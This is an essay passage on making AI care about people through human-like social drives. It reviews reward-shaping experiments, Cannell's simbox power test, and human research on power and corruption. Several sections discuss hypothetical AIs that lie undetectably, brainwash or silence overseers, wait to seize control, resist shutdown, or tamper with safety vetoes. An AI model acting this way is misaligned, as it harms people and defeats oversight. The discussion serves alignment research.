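Researchers have been building social motives into the rewards of simulated agents for years, although not Byrnes's four drives. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, used a formula from behavioural economics:

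felt reward = own reward − α × (how far others are ahead, on average) − β × (how far others are behind, on average)

The α term is a simple form of envy and the β term a simple form of guilt. The team got its strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05. With those values, an agent with 4 apples loses 10 points to envy if one of the four other players has 12 and the rest have 4. An agent with 12 apples loses only 0.4 points to guilt if the other four have 4 each.

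Groups of five agents played two games. In one, Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clean a polluted water supply, and cleaning earns nothing. Ordinary selfish learners did badly, and adding envy didn't help. But when all five agents felt guilt, two of them regularly cleaned and the group collected far more apples.

In Harvest, apples grow back only if players leave enough of them unpicked. Guilt helped a little here, but envy helped much more, and one envious agent out of five was enough. Agents could fine each other, which took 1 point from the punisher and 50 from the target, and the envious agent fined those who overpicked. The apples lasted, although the fines destroyed a huge share of the group's earnings.

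The Harvest result complicates the plan to leave out hostile drives, because envy protected the common supply of apples, and envy in this model looks a lot like hostility. In a separate two-player game, envious agents pressed a button that took apples away from a richer player, although they gained nothing by it. Byrnes can reply that these agents learned by trial and error and couldn't plan. An agent that could plan might see that the apples were running out and fine the overpickers for everyone's sake. The experiment fits this reply, because the benefit disappeared when the researchers delayed the feelings of guilt or envy. The feelings seem to have worked as an early warning for agents that couldn't connect overpicking with a shortage much later.

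In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022) tested a different reward in the same two games. Each agent weights its own reward by a number α and other agents' rewards by 1 − α, so an agent with α = 1 is completely selfish and one with α = 0 is completely selfless. A second number sets how much the agent prefers equal rewards. Agents with both altruistic and fairness preferences earned more in total, and shared it more equally, than either selfish or inequity-averse agents. Altruism led them to contribute and fairness made the contributions mutual, which suggests that altruism alone doesn't fully solve the problem.

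In these studies, researchers chose the strength of each motive by hand. Mehta and Shah (2026), in *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, tried to estimate the strength of guilt from human data instead. They used data from 40 volunteers who chose between a sure payment and a gamble, sometimes for both themselves and a partner. They measured guilt as how much unhappier volunteers became about a partner's loss when they, rather than the partner, had made the choice. The estimate was 1.118 with a standard error of 7.39, so the data are consistent with no guilt.

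The volunteers chose the safe option for themselves and a partner 48% of the time. Mehta and Shah then trained pairs of agents on a similar game, using four strengths of guilt.

| Guilt penalty | Safe choices | Total return per episode |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 22.7 |
| 0.5 | 15% | 20.4 |
| 1 | 40% | 20.1 |
| 1.118 | 46% | 18.4 |

The strongest penalty came closest to the human figure, but the researchers trained each version only once, so the difference between the last two rows could be luck. Their goal was to match people, whereas anyone testing the Improvement standard would have to decide whether more safe choices are kinder. Guilt made agents more cautious on their partners' behalf, but not necessarily more generous, because both players face the same odds. If the gamble is better on average for the agent that chooses, it is better on average for the partner too, and the selfish agents'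 preference for gambling suggests that it usually was.

The fall in total return is smaller than it looks because the returns seem to include the guilt penalty itself. Adding the penalty back raises the last figure from 18.4 to about 21.3.

### Sharing a partner's hunger

Guilt and envy involve comparing rewards, but the experiments in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (Yoshida and Man, 2024) are closer to sympathy in Byrnes's sense, because one agent's discomfort became part of another's. The experiments were based on studies of capuchin monkeys that share food through a mesh. One simulated agent, the Possessor, has food and can eat it or pass it to the other, the Partner, which can only wait. Each agent is either full or hungry, and a full agent has a 10% chance of becoming hungry at each step. The episode ends if either agent stays hungry for ten steps.

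The Possessor gets reward when its discomfort falls. The researchers compared four versions of it, with 20 training runs each. One cared only about its own hunger. Another could also see whether the Partner was hungry. A third couldn't see this, but half of the Partner's discomfort counted as its own:

discomfort = own discomfort + 0.5 × Partner's discomfort

The last version had both the information and the shared discomfort. Only the two versions with shared discomfort learned to feed the Partner reliably. Without it, the agent had no incentive to help, so information about the Partner's hunger made no difference.

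The weight of 0.5 is a simple counterpart of sympathy strength, and arithmetic gives a rough idea of what other weights would do. Hunger adds about 2.9 to an agent's discomfort. If the Possessor is full and the Partner is hungry, passing food relieves the Partner but leaves the Possessor with a 10% chance of becoming hungry. A Possessor that looks one step ahead would therefore pass food only if the weight is above 0.1. If both are hungry, the Possessor feeds itself first unless the weight is above 1. So a weight of 0.05 would have no effect on behavior, 0.5 makes the agent help once its own needs are met, and 2 makes it put the Partner first.

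When the Possessor shared the Partner's discomfort but couldn't see its hunger, it passed food far more often than necessary. In a later version of the game, where energy varies continuously and too much is as bad as too little, it fed the Partner at all sorts of energy levels. This is a mild form of the over-strong sympathy problem, because the agent had a motive to help but didn't know what help was needed. The worse form can't occur here because the Partner has no wishes for the Possessor to override.

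*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025), by the same two researchers, removes an unrealistic feature of the original set-up, which gave the Possessor direct access to its Partner's exact state. Each agent now shows its state through an outward expression made up of five numbers. The Possessor learns how its own expressions correspond to its own states, then uses this to infer the Partner's state from the Partner's expression. In a small world where the Possessor had to carry food to the Partner, pairs survived about 350 steps when the Possessor could read the Partner's state but didn't share its discomfort, about 2,100 with shared discomfort alone, and 2,600 to 2,800 with both.

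This resembles one of Byrnes's options for AGI, in which the system learns about others' feelings from its own. It worked partly because the two agents had identical rules linking feelings to expressions, which an AGI and a person wouldn't have. Even when the Possessor's reading of expressions was random and untrained, pairs with shared discomfort survived for more than 1,100 steps on average, and the researchers don't yet fully understand why.

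Yi Zeng's group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences models empathy with networks that imitate features of the brain. The group earlier applied a model of affective empathy, in which an agent picks up another's distress, to a rescue task. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) describes an agent that imagines the results of its actions and takes other agents' perspective before it acts. The test scenario comes from a Chinese story in which a boy, Sima Guang, smashes a water vat to save a child who has fallen in. The agent has to balance completing its own task, carrying out the rescue and limiting the damage. This tests judgment better than food sharing does, because helping involves breaking something. But the scenario is still very small, and the right answer is clear to any human.

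### Do kind agents get exploited?

Agents that are kinder than typical people can be exploited. Hughes and colleagues described their guilty agents as "quite exploitable". Groups solved the Cleanup game only when enough of their agents had guilt, because agents without it could stay in the orchard while the others cleaned.

*An LLM-based Agent Simulation Approach to Study Moral Evolution* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives a more mixed answer. It simulates a hunter-gatherer society whose members are language models. Agents hunt, gather, share, talk, rob, fight and have children, who inherit their parent's moral type. Universal agents help everyone and harm no one, even when others exploit them. Reciprocal agents help those who treat them well. Kin-focused agents care only about family, and selfish agents care only about themselves, although they still reproduce.

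Each run began with two agents of each type. A type survived if it had at least one living member at step 80.

| Setting | Runs | Universal survived | Reciprocal survived | Kin-focused survived | Selfish survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful food, types visible | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Less time to talk | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Types hidden | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
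| All settings | 20 | 12 | 10 | 8 | 4 |

When food was plentiful, kin-focused agents exploited universal agents by joining group hunts, accepting their help and putting the surplus into their own families. Kin-focused agents survived more often than any other type in those conditions. But universal agents survived in the most runs overall, and in every run where agents couldn't see each other's types. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the disadvantages of judging others. Reciprocal agents sometimes mistook a cooperative neighbour for a selfish one, while universal agents didn't need to judge anyone and never did anything that looked hostile. Selfish agents often attacked each other.

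With so few runs, a difference between two and three out of four means little. Zhou and colleagues conclude that selfishness did badly in every setting, but when food was plentiful, selfish agents survived as often as reciprocal ones. A larger limitation for social-instinct specifications is that the researchers told each agent its moral type in a written prompt. The simulation therefore tests what happens to kind agents in a mixed society, not whether a reward function would produce them.

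Reciprocity is the usual protection against exploitation. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) addresses how an agent that sees only its own reward can keep cooperating, resist exploitation and get an uncooperative partner to cooperate. But reciprocity would be a poor replacement for sympathy in an AGI, because the people who most need its help may have nothing to offer in return.

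Survival is also the wrong measure of the harm, because the victims of exploiting a kind AGI may be other people, as in Hewson's case of a user who asks for help in hurting someone else. In these games, the exploited agent itself loses food or apples. Harm to others would not show up in a simbox that contains only decent agents, so testers would have to add agents that lie about their needs and ask for help with cruel projects, and score the kind agents partly on what happens to everyone else.

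## Staying caring when the agent holds power over others

An agent in a simulated village may share food because it cares about its neighbours or because it needs them. Testers can't tell which until the neighbours have nothing left to offer and no way to retaliate. Under the Robustness standard, testers therefore judge a specification by the condition in which its agents behave worst.

### The lowest score counts

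The scores below are invented, and the floor is again 40. They show how judging agents by their lowest score differs from judging them by their average.

| Condition | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| Equal power, others watching | 95 | 60 |
| Equal power, in secret | 90 | 58 |
| Power over others, others watching | 85 | 57 |
| Power over others, in secret | 10 | 55 |
| **Average** | 70 | 57.5 |
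| **Lowest** | 10 | 55 |

Agent X fails despite having the better average. Testers could even inflate that average by accident. Adding ten more conditions like the easiest one would raise it to about 88 but leave the lowest score at 10.

The average is probably not a fair summary here, because it lets good behaviour in one condition make up for bad behaviour in another. Agent X is generous to equals, who could have managed without its help, but ruthless to those who can't do anything about it. An AGI with power over everyone it deals with would also operate mostly in the condition where Agent X scores 10.

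Using the lowest score has drawbacks too. Higher scores don't affect the result, so Agent Y passes without being especially kind. The lowest score also covers only the conditions that testers thought of, which is one reason to ask how much to trust a pass.

### Cannell's final choice

Jacob Cannell describes a test of extreme power in *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*. He would start with simple tests in small worlds and keep the full version for the most promising agents. It has four steps:

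1. Agents grow up in a simulated world with little technology. Magic takes technology's place, and it includes both doomsday weapons and ways to raise the dead.
2. The agents learn, cooperate and compete to survive.
3. One of them acquires magic so powerful that the others can't resist it.
4. The winner chooses. It can bring all the other agents back to life and empower them permanently, but only by giving up its own life. Or it can rule permanently at their expense, and the dead stay dead.

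Cannell sees this as a stand-in for a choice a real AGI might face between making great sacrifices to empower people and putting its own survival first.

The human judges who score altruism could also search an agent's past and present thoughts and compare them with those of other agents. Their ratings would not go back into the simulation, so agents couldn't learn to please the judges. Learning to please raters is a common problem when developers train AI systems on human ratings.

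In Cannell's other measure, the losers choose which winner's finished world to live in. He compares this to the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism in economics, which measures how much a person's decision raises or lowers everyone else's welfare. Suppose a winner revives 50 agents who each value their new life at 80 points, with death counting as zero. The winner's effect on others is then 4,000 points. A winner who leaves them dead scores zero, and one who keeps them alive in misery scores below zero.

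Having the losers choose among worlds only ranks the winners, though. If every winner is a tyrant, the losers will pick the mildest one. To compare winners with a fixed baseline, testers would have to add an option such as staying dead. They would also have to copy the losers' minds from before the winner took power, since a winner could otherwise win votes by brainwashing its subjects.

In *Blog post review: LOVE in a simbox* (2022), Peter McCluskey wrote that a well-designed simulation would show whether an AGI helps other agents or sets out to conquer the world. Cannell replied that it might do both, because a fully aligned agent might conquer the world to stop an unaligned one from doing so. He thought the real test was what the agent does after conquering.

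This reply explains the final choice, but scoring only that choice would be a mistake. Many people would regard seizing power without consent as a failure of care in itself. Testers can record how the winner treated others while gaining power as a separate condition. Under the Robustness standard, a low enough score on that condition is a fail, whatever the winner does later.

### What the final choice would miss

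In Cannell's test, the caring option ends the winner's life. The test therefore measures whether an agent will give up power, but provides little evidence of how it would use power over many years. People who build an AGI usually want it to keep running, so they would need a further option in which the winner stays in charge for centuries and nobody can remove it.

A winner that craved admiration might choose to die to save everyone because doing so would make it the most admired agent in the history of its world. A stricter version of the test would hide the choice, so that the revived agents never learned that anyone had saved them.

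Cannell worries about a related problem. If agents believe that a god will judge them after death, they have a selfish reason to be good, and testers can't tell how they would act without it. He suggests testing agents in worlds without such beliefs, or in worlds whose gods judge something unrelated to kindness. His example is the Aztec afterlife, where a person's fate depended largely on how they died, and people killed by lightning or drowning went to a special paradise.

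McCluskey is more concerned about scale. He thinks a small village would probably reveal many kinds of psychopathy, but not how an agent treats outsiders. A world with few resources might also make an agent less ambitious than it would be in ours. Cannell estimates that a thousand high-end graphics chips could run 100 to 1,000 agents at normal speed or faster, but only if the agents shared most of their skills, concepts and memories. If the winner spared near-copies of itself, we would learn little about how it would treat people. Cannell proposes putting the copies in separate worlds and filling out each population with characters that the simulation generates as needed, but these characters may be too simple to count as victims.

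One of McCluskey's readers goes further, arguing that the test is useful only if the other agents are intelligent and human-like, and that nobody will be able to make such agents without first copying human minds into computers. Cannell hopes to avoid this by training agents to care about many different kinds of beings, so that humans would be one more kind. That would be a good result, but the plan assumes that the training works, which is what the test is supposed to check.

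The caring option may also reward the wrong thing. In *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety* (2022), Byrnes argues that empowering people is different from caring about what they want power for. People use money, health and knowledge to get things like friendship, beauty and fun. An AGI that cared only about their power would not want them to use it up. It might replace trust between friends with a more efficient system of automatic contracts, then remove people's desire for friendship.

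Cannell answered that the AGI could aim to make people powerful by a certain date, such as 2048, and not care what they did with that power in 2049. Byrnes agreed that an AGI with exactly that goal wouldn't have the problem, but questioned whether training would produce it. The final choice can't show which goal training produced, because an agent that values others' power and an agent that values others' happiness would both revive the other agents. Testers could tell the two apart by letting the revived agents spend their power on something frivolous and giving the winner a chance to interfere. This again requires the winner to survive.

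### Does honesty need a chance of detection?

Byrnes has not settled on a test like Cannell's, but he spent a long time on the underlying question of whether human-like virtue would survive a huge imbalance of power. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* presents his thinking as another argument between a pessimist and an optimist.

The pessimist starts with the desire for status. According to a theory popular among Byrnes's colleagues, people mostly act to increase their future prestige and hide this from themselves. Byrnes thinks the theory explains less than its supporters claim, but the motive is real and sometimes very important. A superintelligent AI with this motive might brainwash people into adoring it, then alter their brains so they could adore it more than any human can today.

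Honesty seems to have a similar weakness. Byrnes thinks he is more honest than average, but when he is tempted to lie, he pictures someone catching him and feels ashamed. He pictures this because it could happen, even if it isn't likely. A powerful enough AI could find lies that nobody could conceivably detect, and then nothing would stop it from telling them. The pessimist concludes that Approval Reward can make agents of similar power cooperate, because they can catch and shame one another, but can't make a superintelligence treat humans well.

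The optimist replies that people also care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character. They can't be scheming to win the cartoon character's praise, since it doesn't exist. (The pessimist points out that some fans write stories in which their hero compliments them. The optimist says this is very uncommon.)

Byrnes worries about being caught in a lie, even by someone who wouldn't much mind. But he happily disagrees with people in public when he is confident that he's right, even though he knows they will think less of him. If he mainly feared disapproval, the disagreement should worry him more than the lie. He concludes that he takes pride in being honest and correct, and fears falling short of that, especially in public but also in private.

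This is one person's introspection, and it can't rule out subtler explanations. One reader of the post suggested that being right comes with a faint expectation that others will eventually agree. If so, Byrnes might be putting up with disapproval now in the hope of approval later.

Research on pride partly supports the pessimist. *Cross cultural regularities in pride* (Sznycer et al., 2017) tested the idea that pride evolved to steer people towards acts that win respect. If so, people should expect to feel more pride about acts that their local audience would value more, and tests in 16 nations supported this. This suggests that the audience sets the standard for pride, and a powerful agent's audience may be made up of flatterers. The finding doesn't show that pride needs an actual audience, since people can anticipate approval while alone.

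### The price of a betrayal

Some arithmetic makes the disagreement clearer. Suppose an agent could gain *b* by betraying someone. It refrains if

*p* × *s* + *r* > *b*

Here *p* is the agent's estimate of the chance of detection, *s* is the shame it would feel if someone found out, and *r* is the loss of pride it would feel even if no one did. Agent A has only shame (*s* = 100, *r* = 0), and Agent B has only private pride (*s* = 0, *r* = 15).

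| Situation | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| *b* = 10, *p* = 0.2 | Refrains (20 > 10) | Refrains (15 > 10) |
| *b* = 10, *p* = 0.01 | Betrays (1 < 10) | Refrains (15 > 10) |
| *b* = 1,000, *p* = 0.01 | Betrays (1 < 1,000) | Betrays (15 < 1,000) |

The two agents behave identically in ordinary life, where the chance of detection is one in five. If anything, A looks safer because it has more to lose. Their behavior differs only when secrecy is nearly perfect.

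Power makes secrecy easier for an agent. It also lets the agent silence or brainwash anyone who finds out, which lowers *s*, and gain far more from a betrayal, which raises *b*. All three changes favour betrayal, and only *r* is left to offset them.

Testers can estimate *r* in a simulation by giving an agent chances to betray others that it believes nobody could ever discover, and raising the gain until it accepts. If it accepts at 15, *r* is about 15. They can then repeat the test with a known chance of detection. If the agent now holds out until 35 when *p* is 0.2, *s* is (35 − 15) / 0.2, or 100. The calculation depends on what the agent believes, so Cannell's judging gods complicate it. An agent that is certain a god will see everything has *p* = 1, so Agent A would refuse any bribe below 100 and appear principled.

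Raising *r* from 15 to 1,500 would let Agent B pass the third row of the table, but it would still fail at a gain of 10,000. Under the Robustness standard, any fixed threshold is a problem if the agent may one day have enough power to gain more than that.

There are two possible solutions. The agent's loss of pride could grow with the seriousness of the betrayal, so that betraying a million people felt far worse than betraying one. This would help whenever large gains require large wrongs, but not when a small lie could bring a huge gain. Alternatively, the agent could rule out betrayal before comparing any gains, as most people do when somebody offers them money to hurt their child.

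### Fear of failure instead of pride

Designers could also try to make betrayal unattractive to an agent with no pride. A commenter on Byrnes's post recommended risk-averse AI, an idea that William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley set out in *Risk-Averse AIs*. Such an AI would prefer a modest, reliable payment to a gamble on taking over the world.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI's satisfaction from *x* dollars is 1 − e^(−*x*/100), which never exceeds 1 however much the AI owns. A guaranteed $500 gives a satisfaction of 0.993. A takeover that succeeds 99% of the time, and otherwise leaves the AI with nothing, gives an expected satisfaction of at most 0.99, so the AI chooses the $500. But if the chance of success rises to 99.9%, the expected satisfaction rises to nearly 0.999, and the AI chooses the takeover.

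The reader answers that we could make the payment more certain than the takeover, for example by letting the AI control the account. Byrnes replies that once an AI can act in the world without anyone checking, our offers are worth nothing to it, because it can take what it wants without risk. Risk aversion may be useful while people are still in control, but a test of power starts when they no longer are. Byrnes warns that a ruthless agent that fears detection will wait until it has a very good plan.

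### An imagined judge

If shame and caution both fade as power grows, the proposal depends on *r*. Byrnes explains where *r* might come from in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (2026). In his example, Alex admires Hugh, who prizes honesty. Alex would love Hugh's approval and could get it by tricking Hugh into thinking he is honest. The trick would please the real Hugh later, but as soon as Alex considers it, he imagines Hugh being appalled by the plan itself. This makes the plan feel bad now, so Alex is inclined to drop it.

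This resembles a solution to an older problem in AI safety. An agent that tries to get the highest score from a human judge has a reason to deceive or brainwash the judge. The AI researcher Abram Demski pointed out in 2018 that this reason disappears if the judge, as they are now, evaluates each plan before the agent acts, because they wouldn't approve a plan to brainwash them. A real person can't evaluate every plan, because an agent may consider several a second. The agent therefore needs a stand-in for the judge inside its own thinking, and Byrnes suggests that human pride already works this way.

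The stand-in is attractive when the agent holds power over the real Hugh, because that power gives it no obvious reason to tamper with the imagined one. But Byrnes says that Alex may go ahead with the trick anyway if other considerations outweigh his distaste. A large enough gain can then offset *r*, and nothing in the mechanism guarantees that Alex will stay honest.

A reader of that post also objected that no feedback would correct imagined approval if it drifted away from what is actually good. For a powerful agent, there may be no good way to provide that feedback. If the agent keeps learning about Hugh from real people who are too frightened to criticise it, it will learn that Hugh approves of everything. If it stops updating its idea of Hugh, the imagined Hugh will have no sensible opinion about situations that arise later. Byrnes calls the general version of this problem the "visceral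 reaction updating dilemma" and leans towards letting the agent keep learning, as people do.

### Two routes to pride

Whether the imagined judge values honesty or flattery depends on how the agent came to take pride in things. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* describes two routes to pride, which Byrnes regards as ends of a spectrum, and illustrates them with Bob, who becomes a proud wine connoisseur.

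On the person-first route, Bob's friends or favourite celebrities think that knowing about wine is wonderful. He finds it rewarding when they light up as he talks about it, and soon he enjoys just imagining their reaction. On the desire-first route, Bob already loves the taste of wine. He finds it exciting to see others enthuse about it, and he comes to admire them. Since they would think well of a wine lover, he feels proud of being one.

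Byrnes suspects that a second process leads from desire to pride, in which thoughts about one's own pleasure spill over into thoughts about other people's. He used to attribute this to a mistaken belief that others share one's tastes. That would be bad news, because a clever AGI would soon correct the mistake. He now leans towards some form of cross-talk between thoughts, which doesn't depend on a false belief and would therefore be more likely to last. But he is quite uncertain, and thinks the question is important to settle.

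Programmers who wanted an honest AGI could try the person-first route by making it admire Hugh. They could choose whose approval it wanted, for example with software that recognises Hugh on video, but they couldn't control which of Hugh's values it picked up. Hugh might praise the AGI for an honest answer one day and a flattering one the next. He expresses approval both times, so the AGI would tend to learn to seek signs of approval, by lying if necessary. Byrnes also thinks that seeming honest is easier to learn than being honest, because people react immediately to how the AGI comes across.

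One possible remedy is to let the AGI learn decent ways to earn approval, then stop this part of its learning before it discovers deception. Byrnes doubts that it would learn the decent ways first.

For the desire-first route, Byrnes would make the AGI dislike confusion and enjoy understanding things. By itself this doesn't make the AGI safer, since any agent with goals has reason to avoid confusion. Combined with Approval Reward, though, it could make the AGI admire people who are clear and truthful, and take pride in being like them. He thinks this is how he became so scrupulous himself.

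The difference matters most when the AGI gains power over people. An AGI that wants signs of Hugh's approval can then get as many as it likes by threatening him or altering his brain. But controlling Hugh doesn't help an AGI whose pride rests on a love of understanding, because his forced agreement doesn't make anything clearer. This is a good reason to prefer the desire-first route, although it is only an argument about an untested mechanism. Byrnes admits he may also like the idea because it is familiar. He would still give the AGI some desire for real people's approval, because it has to share its findings with them and because that desire also has good effects, such as respect for democratic fairness.

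### Possible but not automatic

Byrnes concludes that virtue can survive extreme imbalances of power, but "it's not automatic" and happens only in a certain kind of set-up. His evidence that it is possible is that some people sometimes act on their self-image when they are confident that no one will ever know, or even when they expect those they care about most to despise them for it. If a few people sometimes do this, brains can do it, and researchers can try to find out how.

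That is enough to justify the research, but it falls well short of the Robustness standard, which such people would fail if they behaved this way only sometimes. They also live among others who could stop them if they went too far. One critic of the Alex and Hugh post suggested that some people do good partly because of limits such as modest intelligence, and that someone would remove any such limits from an AGI. How people behave when others can't stop them is an empirical question, and the optimist's single example, Singapore's long-serving leader Lee Kuan Yew, doesn't settle it.

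Byrnes's best case of desire-first pride produces honesty, but the standard is about care. A truthful agent could still announce that it intends to rule everyone. Byrnes does suggest a desire-first route to compassion, in which people learn that it is good to have compassionate people around, come to admire them, and then take pride in being compassionate too. But this route begins with benefiting from other people's kindness. An agent that no longer needs that kindness might stop valuing it, and its pride in compassion could fade for lack of reward. Sympathy Reward would still make it care how people feel, though not whether they consent. The agent therefore needs to take pride in respecting people's wishes even when it doesn't need those people, and Byrnes has not yet described an innate desire that would lead to this pride.

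The arrangement is also strangely indirect. Byrnes admits that if he knew about AI but nothing about humans, he would never try to make a machine truthful by giving it a taste for understanding, a separate system for social approval and some poorly understood interaction between the two. His pessimist finds it terrifying to rely on such a complicated system when the balance of power is unlike anything in history. His optimist thinks it may look complicated only because nobody understands it well, and that a simpler principle might lie behind it. The optimist would be surprised if the best plan for AGI turned out to copy biology.

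## How people treat those they have power over

Agents that matched people in every condition would treat those they had power over as people do. They would therefore fail the Robustness standard, since many powerful people have behaved terribly. The human evidence is still useful because it bears on how often people fail, and on whether power makes them worse or attracts people who were already bad.

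### Power handed out at random

Researchers can't easily separate those two explanations by watching real leaders. Many experiments instead ask volunteers to imagine or remember having power, but the volunteers may then just act as they think powerful people act. In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015), Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues gave people real power over real money.

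Two experiments at a Swiss business school each used a version of the dictator game. In the first, 162 of 478 students were randomly chosen as leaders, each with one or three anonymous followers in the same room. A leader with one follower started with 220 points and the follower with 190. The leader could leave things as they were, give up 10 points to give the follower 20, or take 50 extra points while the follower lost 60. Some leaders could also choose to take 150 extra points while the follower lost 180. With three followers, the leader's gains stayed the same and the followers split the losses.

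| Followers | Largest possible gain for the leader | Loss per follower from a selfish choice | Estimated chance of a selfish choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 60 | 39% |
| 3 | 50 | 20 | 61% |
| 1 | 150 | 60 or 180 | 59% |
| 3 | 150 | 20 or 60 | 78% |

More power clearly led to more selfish choices, but the payoffs in the table suggest some fairly innocent reasons. With three followers, each victim of the milder option lost only 20 points, so some leaders may have felt they were doing little harm. The fourth option also tripled the possible gain. A leader who valued their pride at 100 points would refuse 50 and accept 150 without any change of character. Bendahan and colleagues think power also makes breaking a norm less uncomfortable, but this experiment can't separate that effect from the effect of a larger payoff. The difference matters to designers because strengthening an agent's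 pride won't help for long if power weakens it over time.

The second experiment tested whether leaders would break a norm they had endorsed themselves. Before anyone knew who would lead, 270 students said what a responsible leader should do, and only 3% chose the selfish option. The researchers announced the result, and 168 leaders then made 15 decisions each. After five rounds, 72 of them got two more followers, and after ten rounds they also gained access to the most lucrative option. Among leaders who had not endorsed the selfish option, 47% of those whose power stayed the same never chose it in the last ten rounds, compared with only 19% of those who gained power.

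If the floor were "never break your own stated norm", 81% of the more powerful leaders and 53% of the others would fail. That floor is strict, and the leaders were students aged about 21 playing for an average of $59. Even so, a population like this seems unlikely to pass any demanding version of the Robustness standard.

Leaders who scored high on a questionnaire about honesty behaved better at the start, but the researchers found no sign that honesty protected them from the effect of power. An agent's good record among equals may therefore be a poor guide to how much power will change it. Two older studies that Bendahan and colleagues cite are more encouraging. In one, power increased selfishness mainly in people for whom being moral mattered little to their sense of who they were, and in the other, mainly in people who saw relationships as exchanges. The first result fits Byrnes's hope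 that an agent's pride in its own decency can restrain it.

The effect of power was also more than twice as strong in leaders with high testosterone as in those with low testosterone. This suggests that people's reactions to power depend partly on biological factors. An AGI would have no testosterone, but programmers might find and adjust equivalent factors in it.

### People who seek power

These experiments show how ordinary people behave when put in charge, but most real leaders wanted the job and beat others to it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of people are callous and that they are ten times as likely as other people to reach high office. About a third of high officials would then be callous, even if power never changed anyone.

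Bendahan's results show that selection alone can't explain how leaders treat people, because the leaders were assigned at random. They don't show how much of actual rulers' cruelty comes from selection.

Cannell's final test has the same ambiguity, because its winner becomes all-powerful by competing. If winners behave badly, power may have corrupted ordinary agents, or a few ruthless agents may have won. Testers could find out which by also giving the decisive magic to agents picked at random. The random version would be a better guide to what happens if people train an AGI and put it in charge, while the competitive version would be more relevant if AGIs gain power by competing for it.

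### Status and wealth

The psychologist Paul Piff and colleagues made a related claim about social class in 2012. They reported that drivers of expensive-looking cars were more likely to cut off other drivers and pedestrians, and that higher-class people behaved less ethically in laboratory tests. If that were right, a comfortable position alone might make people callous.

The claim has held up badly. *Social Status and Unethical Behavior* describes two large, preregistered replications of the field studies, neither of which supported the original result. In *A Large Scale Test of the Effect of Social Class on Prosocial Behavior*, Korndörfer, Egloff and Schmukle (2015) used eight large, representative samples and mostly found the opposite pattern. For example, higher-class people were more likely to volunteer and gave a larger percentage of their income to charity.

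Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Stoop (2021), in *Higher socioeconomic status does not predict decreased prosocial behavior in a field experiment*, deliberately misdelivered letters in a Dutch city. Anyone holding a stranger's letter has a little power over that stranger and can use it in secret. The researchers chose 180 rich households, with an average wealth of about €2.5 million, and 180 poor ones, with about €27,000. People could see through each envelope that it held a postcard from a grandfather to his grandson and either cash or a bank-transfer card that only the grandson could use. Rich households sent on 81% of the letters and poor households 38%.

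Financial need explains part of the gap between rich and poor households. Poor households returned 48% of the envelopes with cards but only 28% of those with cash, and they returned fewer the longer it had been since payday. After adjusting for such pressures, Andreoni and colleagues still found a gap of 31 percentage points for the envelopes with cards. But the study covers only one city and one kind of good deed, which takes about three minutes.

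Generosity may also depend on what the giver has plenty of. *Individuals of high socioeconomic status are altruistic in sharing money but egoistic in sharing time* (2022) reports that, in dictator games with 7,772 people in four countries, higher-status people shared more of their money but less of their time. Perhaps they missed the money less. A powerful AGI could likewise be generous with what it has plenty of, so testers should ask it for whatever it is short of.

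This doesn't contradict Bendahan and colleagues, because being rich is different from deciding how much other people get. But it does suggest that comfort alone doesn't explain why powerful people behave badly.

### Parents, infants and Hinton's proposal

A newborn baby can't resist or punish anyone, but most parents still look after theirs. This is probably the best human evidence that care can persist despite an extreme imbalance of power.

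Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, wants developers to make AI care for people as a mother cares for her baby. *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models with 'maternal instincts'* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports on a talk Hinton gave that August. He argued that any smart AI agent will try to stay alive and gain control, so trying to dominate it is the wrong approach. He called a baby's control over its mother the only model we have of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. He expected most AIs with maternal instincts to keep them because they wouldn't want us to die.

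By October 2026, Hinton seemed less sure. According to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People*, he questioned whether a protective drive could last in a system that can change its own code.

TechCentral.ie objects that the mother metaphor stands in for an engineering answer that nobody has. It also cites the philosopher Paul Thagard, who points out that human maternal instincts depend on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms. The first complaint is fair. When someone asked Hinton in November 2025 whether work on the idea had begun, he answered, "Not really." Thagard's point is less of a problem for Byrnes, who wants to work out what such mechanisms compute and write that as code, although none of his four drives is specifically parental.

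Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, tries to formalize part of the idea, with the AI starting out as the child. In a toy world, people get thirsty, and a neural network, the child, can bring them water or earn reward from its own task. A second network, the mother, teaches it which actions are acceptable and then leaves. The child then chooses the acceptable action it values most. With this veto, no reward is large enough to make it choose an unacceptable action. In one experiment, networks with the veto did no avoidable harm in 486 episodes.

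The guarantee holds only while nothing tampers with the veto, and Balogh has no general result on whether the child would choose to keep it, which is what Hinton worries about. The tests also didn't measure whether the child became more capable than its mother.

Real mothers' care is conditional. The anthropologist Sarah Hrdy has studied abandonment and infanticide across species and through human history. In *The Past, Present, and Future of the Human Family*, she says the most obvious generalization is that both increase when other forms of birth control are unavailable. Scientific American's *Our nature is nurture* adds that females may abandon or kill infants they lack the resources to raise. A review of Hrdy's work in The New York Review of Books says that, on this view, neglect and even infanticide can be strategies for maximizing fertility rather than malfunctions.

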